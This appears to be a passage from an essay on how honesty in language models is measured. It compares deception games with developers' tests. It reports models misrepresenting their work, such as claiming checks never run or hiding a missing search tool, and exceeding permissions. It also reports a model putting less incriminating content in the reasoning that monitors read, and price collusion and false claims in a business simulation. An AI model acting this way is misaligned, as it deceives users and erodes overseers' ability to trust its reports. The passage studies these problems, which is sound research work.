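To test whether the effect of reasoning on honesty depends on the task, researchers could have the same models play Matching Pennies after 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. They could also rewrite the dilemmas so that the model itself sends the message and bears the consequences. If the same model lies more after reasoning in the game but less after reasoning in the rewritten dilemmas, the difference comes from the task.

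Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Capraro and others in which people were more honest under time pressure, and conclude that reasoning makes models more honest and people less honest. But the experiments on people used deception games, while the models were tested on different tasks. If the contrast holds when both do the same task, a model that reasons will be more honest than people and a worse simulation of them.

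### From the game to the job

A model's behavior in a game can be a poor guide to its behavior at work. In Four Bridges, where one player secretly knew which room was bad, Claude Opus 5 proposed that room to another player in 90% of its runs. In *AgentDecept*, which checked what models claimed to have done for their users, it made no false reports in the runs that could be clearly classified. A company that judged it only by Four Bridges might have rejected one of the more reliable reporters. One model can't establish a general rule, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model that misleads rivals in a game will also mislead the person it works for.

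Researchers can test whether honesty in games predicts honesty in reports to users by scoring the same models on both and correlating the scores. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the correlation would have to be above 0.7 with eight models, or above about 0.47 with 18. Models from the same developer probably resemble one another, so 18 models may provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would. The best version of this test would use records of real deployments, which developers usually hold.

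### How developers test their own models

OpenAI uses a coding test and a search test, rather than economic games, to check whether Astra deceives users. In the coding test, a model fails if its final message misrepresents its work, for example by claiming a check that it never ran. In the search test, a model gets a task that normally requires a search, but its search tool has been removed, and it fails if it doesn't admit this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed the coding test four times as often as Astra and the search test ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and warns that the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

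To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, a much smaller improvement than in the two deception tests. The flags also cover problems other than deception, such as exceeding permissions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a tenfold improvement on a test designed to provoke failures doesn't imply an equally large one in practice.

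Even the 53% figure may overstate the improvement in conduct. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

Anthropic relies heavily on simulated scenarios to test alignment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls an automated audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that it includes roughly 2,000 scenarios. Opus 5.5 achieved the best result so far. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment testing, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits. Impossible tasks share one of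 the main advantages of games, because the researcher knows that any claim of success is false.

Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation, is closer to an economic game. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short summary of the system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in the simulation, compared with a previous best of $5,478. The summary separately lists price collusion, deception and false claims as problems with the model. Profit alone is a poor score for this kind of simulation because a model can earn more by cheating its suppliers or customers.

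Developers' definitions of honesty also cover more than most games can test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists truthfulness, calibration (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and non-deception, which includes not creating false impressions through framing. The sender in Gneezy's game knows the payoffs for certain and chooses between two fixed sentences, so the game can't test calibration and barely tests framing.

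Developers could still borrow two methods from the games. In the broken-search test, they could vary how much the model gains by appearing to have searched, to see whether it misleads more when the reward is larger. They could also hire people for the same task and take away their search tool. Without human results for comparison, we know that Astra does better than Sol, but not whether either is more honest than a person doing the same work.

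### Human-like or honest?

The right standard depends on what the model is for. An online marketplace that wants to test a rule against false claims needs simulated sellers who lie about as often as real ones. Suppose 1,000 sellers have something to hide, 36% of them would lie, and the rule halves the number of lies. The rule then prevents 180 lies. If the simulated sellers are models that lie only 2% of the time, the rule appears to prevent only 10, and the marketplace may decide that it isn't worth adopting.

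Matching the human lying rate would be a failure for an AI adviser. People can look for an honest human adviser and stay with them, but a model that lies at random in 36% of its conversations gives its users no such option. An AI adviser should also not mislead users with true statements or leave out facts they need, but a game in which the only dishonest option is a false message can't test for either.

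Negotiation is harder because the model has obligations to two people. A client may reasonably want it to keep secret the most they would pay, while the other side may reasonably expect it not to lie about that amount. The model should therefore be free to withhold the amount but not to misstate it. To test this, a game must let the model decline to answer and must score refusals separately from lies.

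A model can be both a simulator and an adviser without contradiction, provided it still tells the researcher the truth about the lies it writes for its characters. A simple test is to have the model play a dishonest seller, then ask it, out of character, whether the seller's claims were true. Repeating the test after 50 simulated deals would show whether lying in the role had begun to affect what the model tells the researcher.
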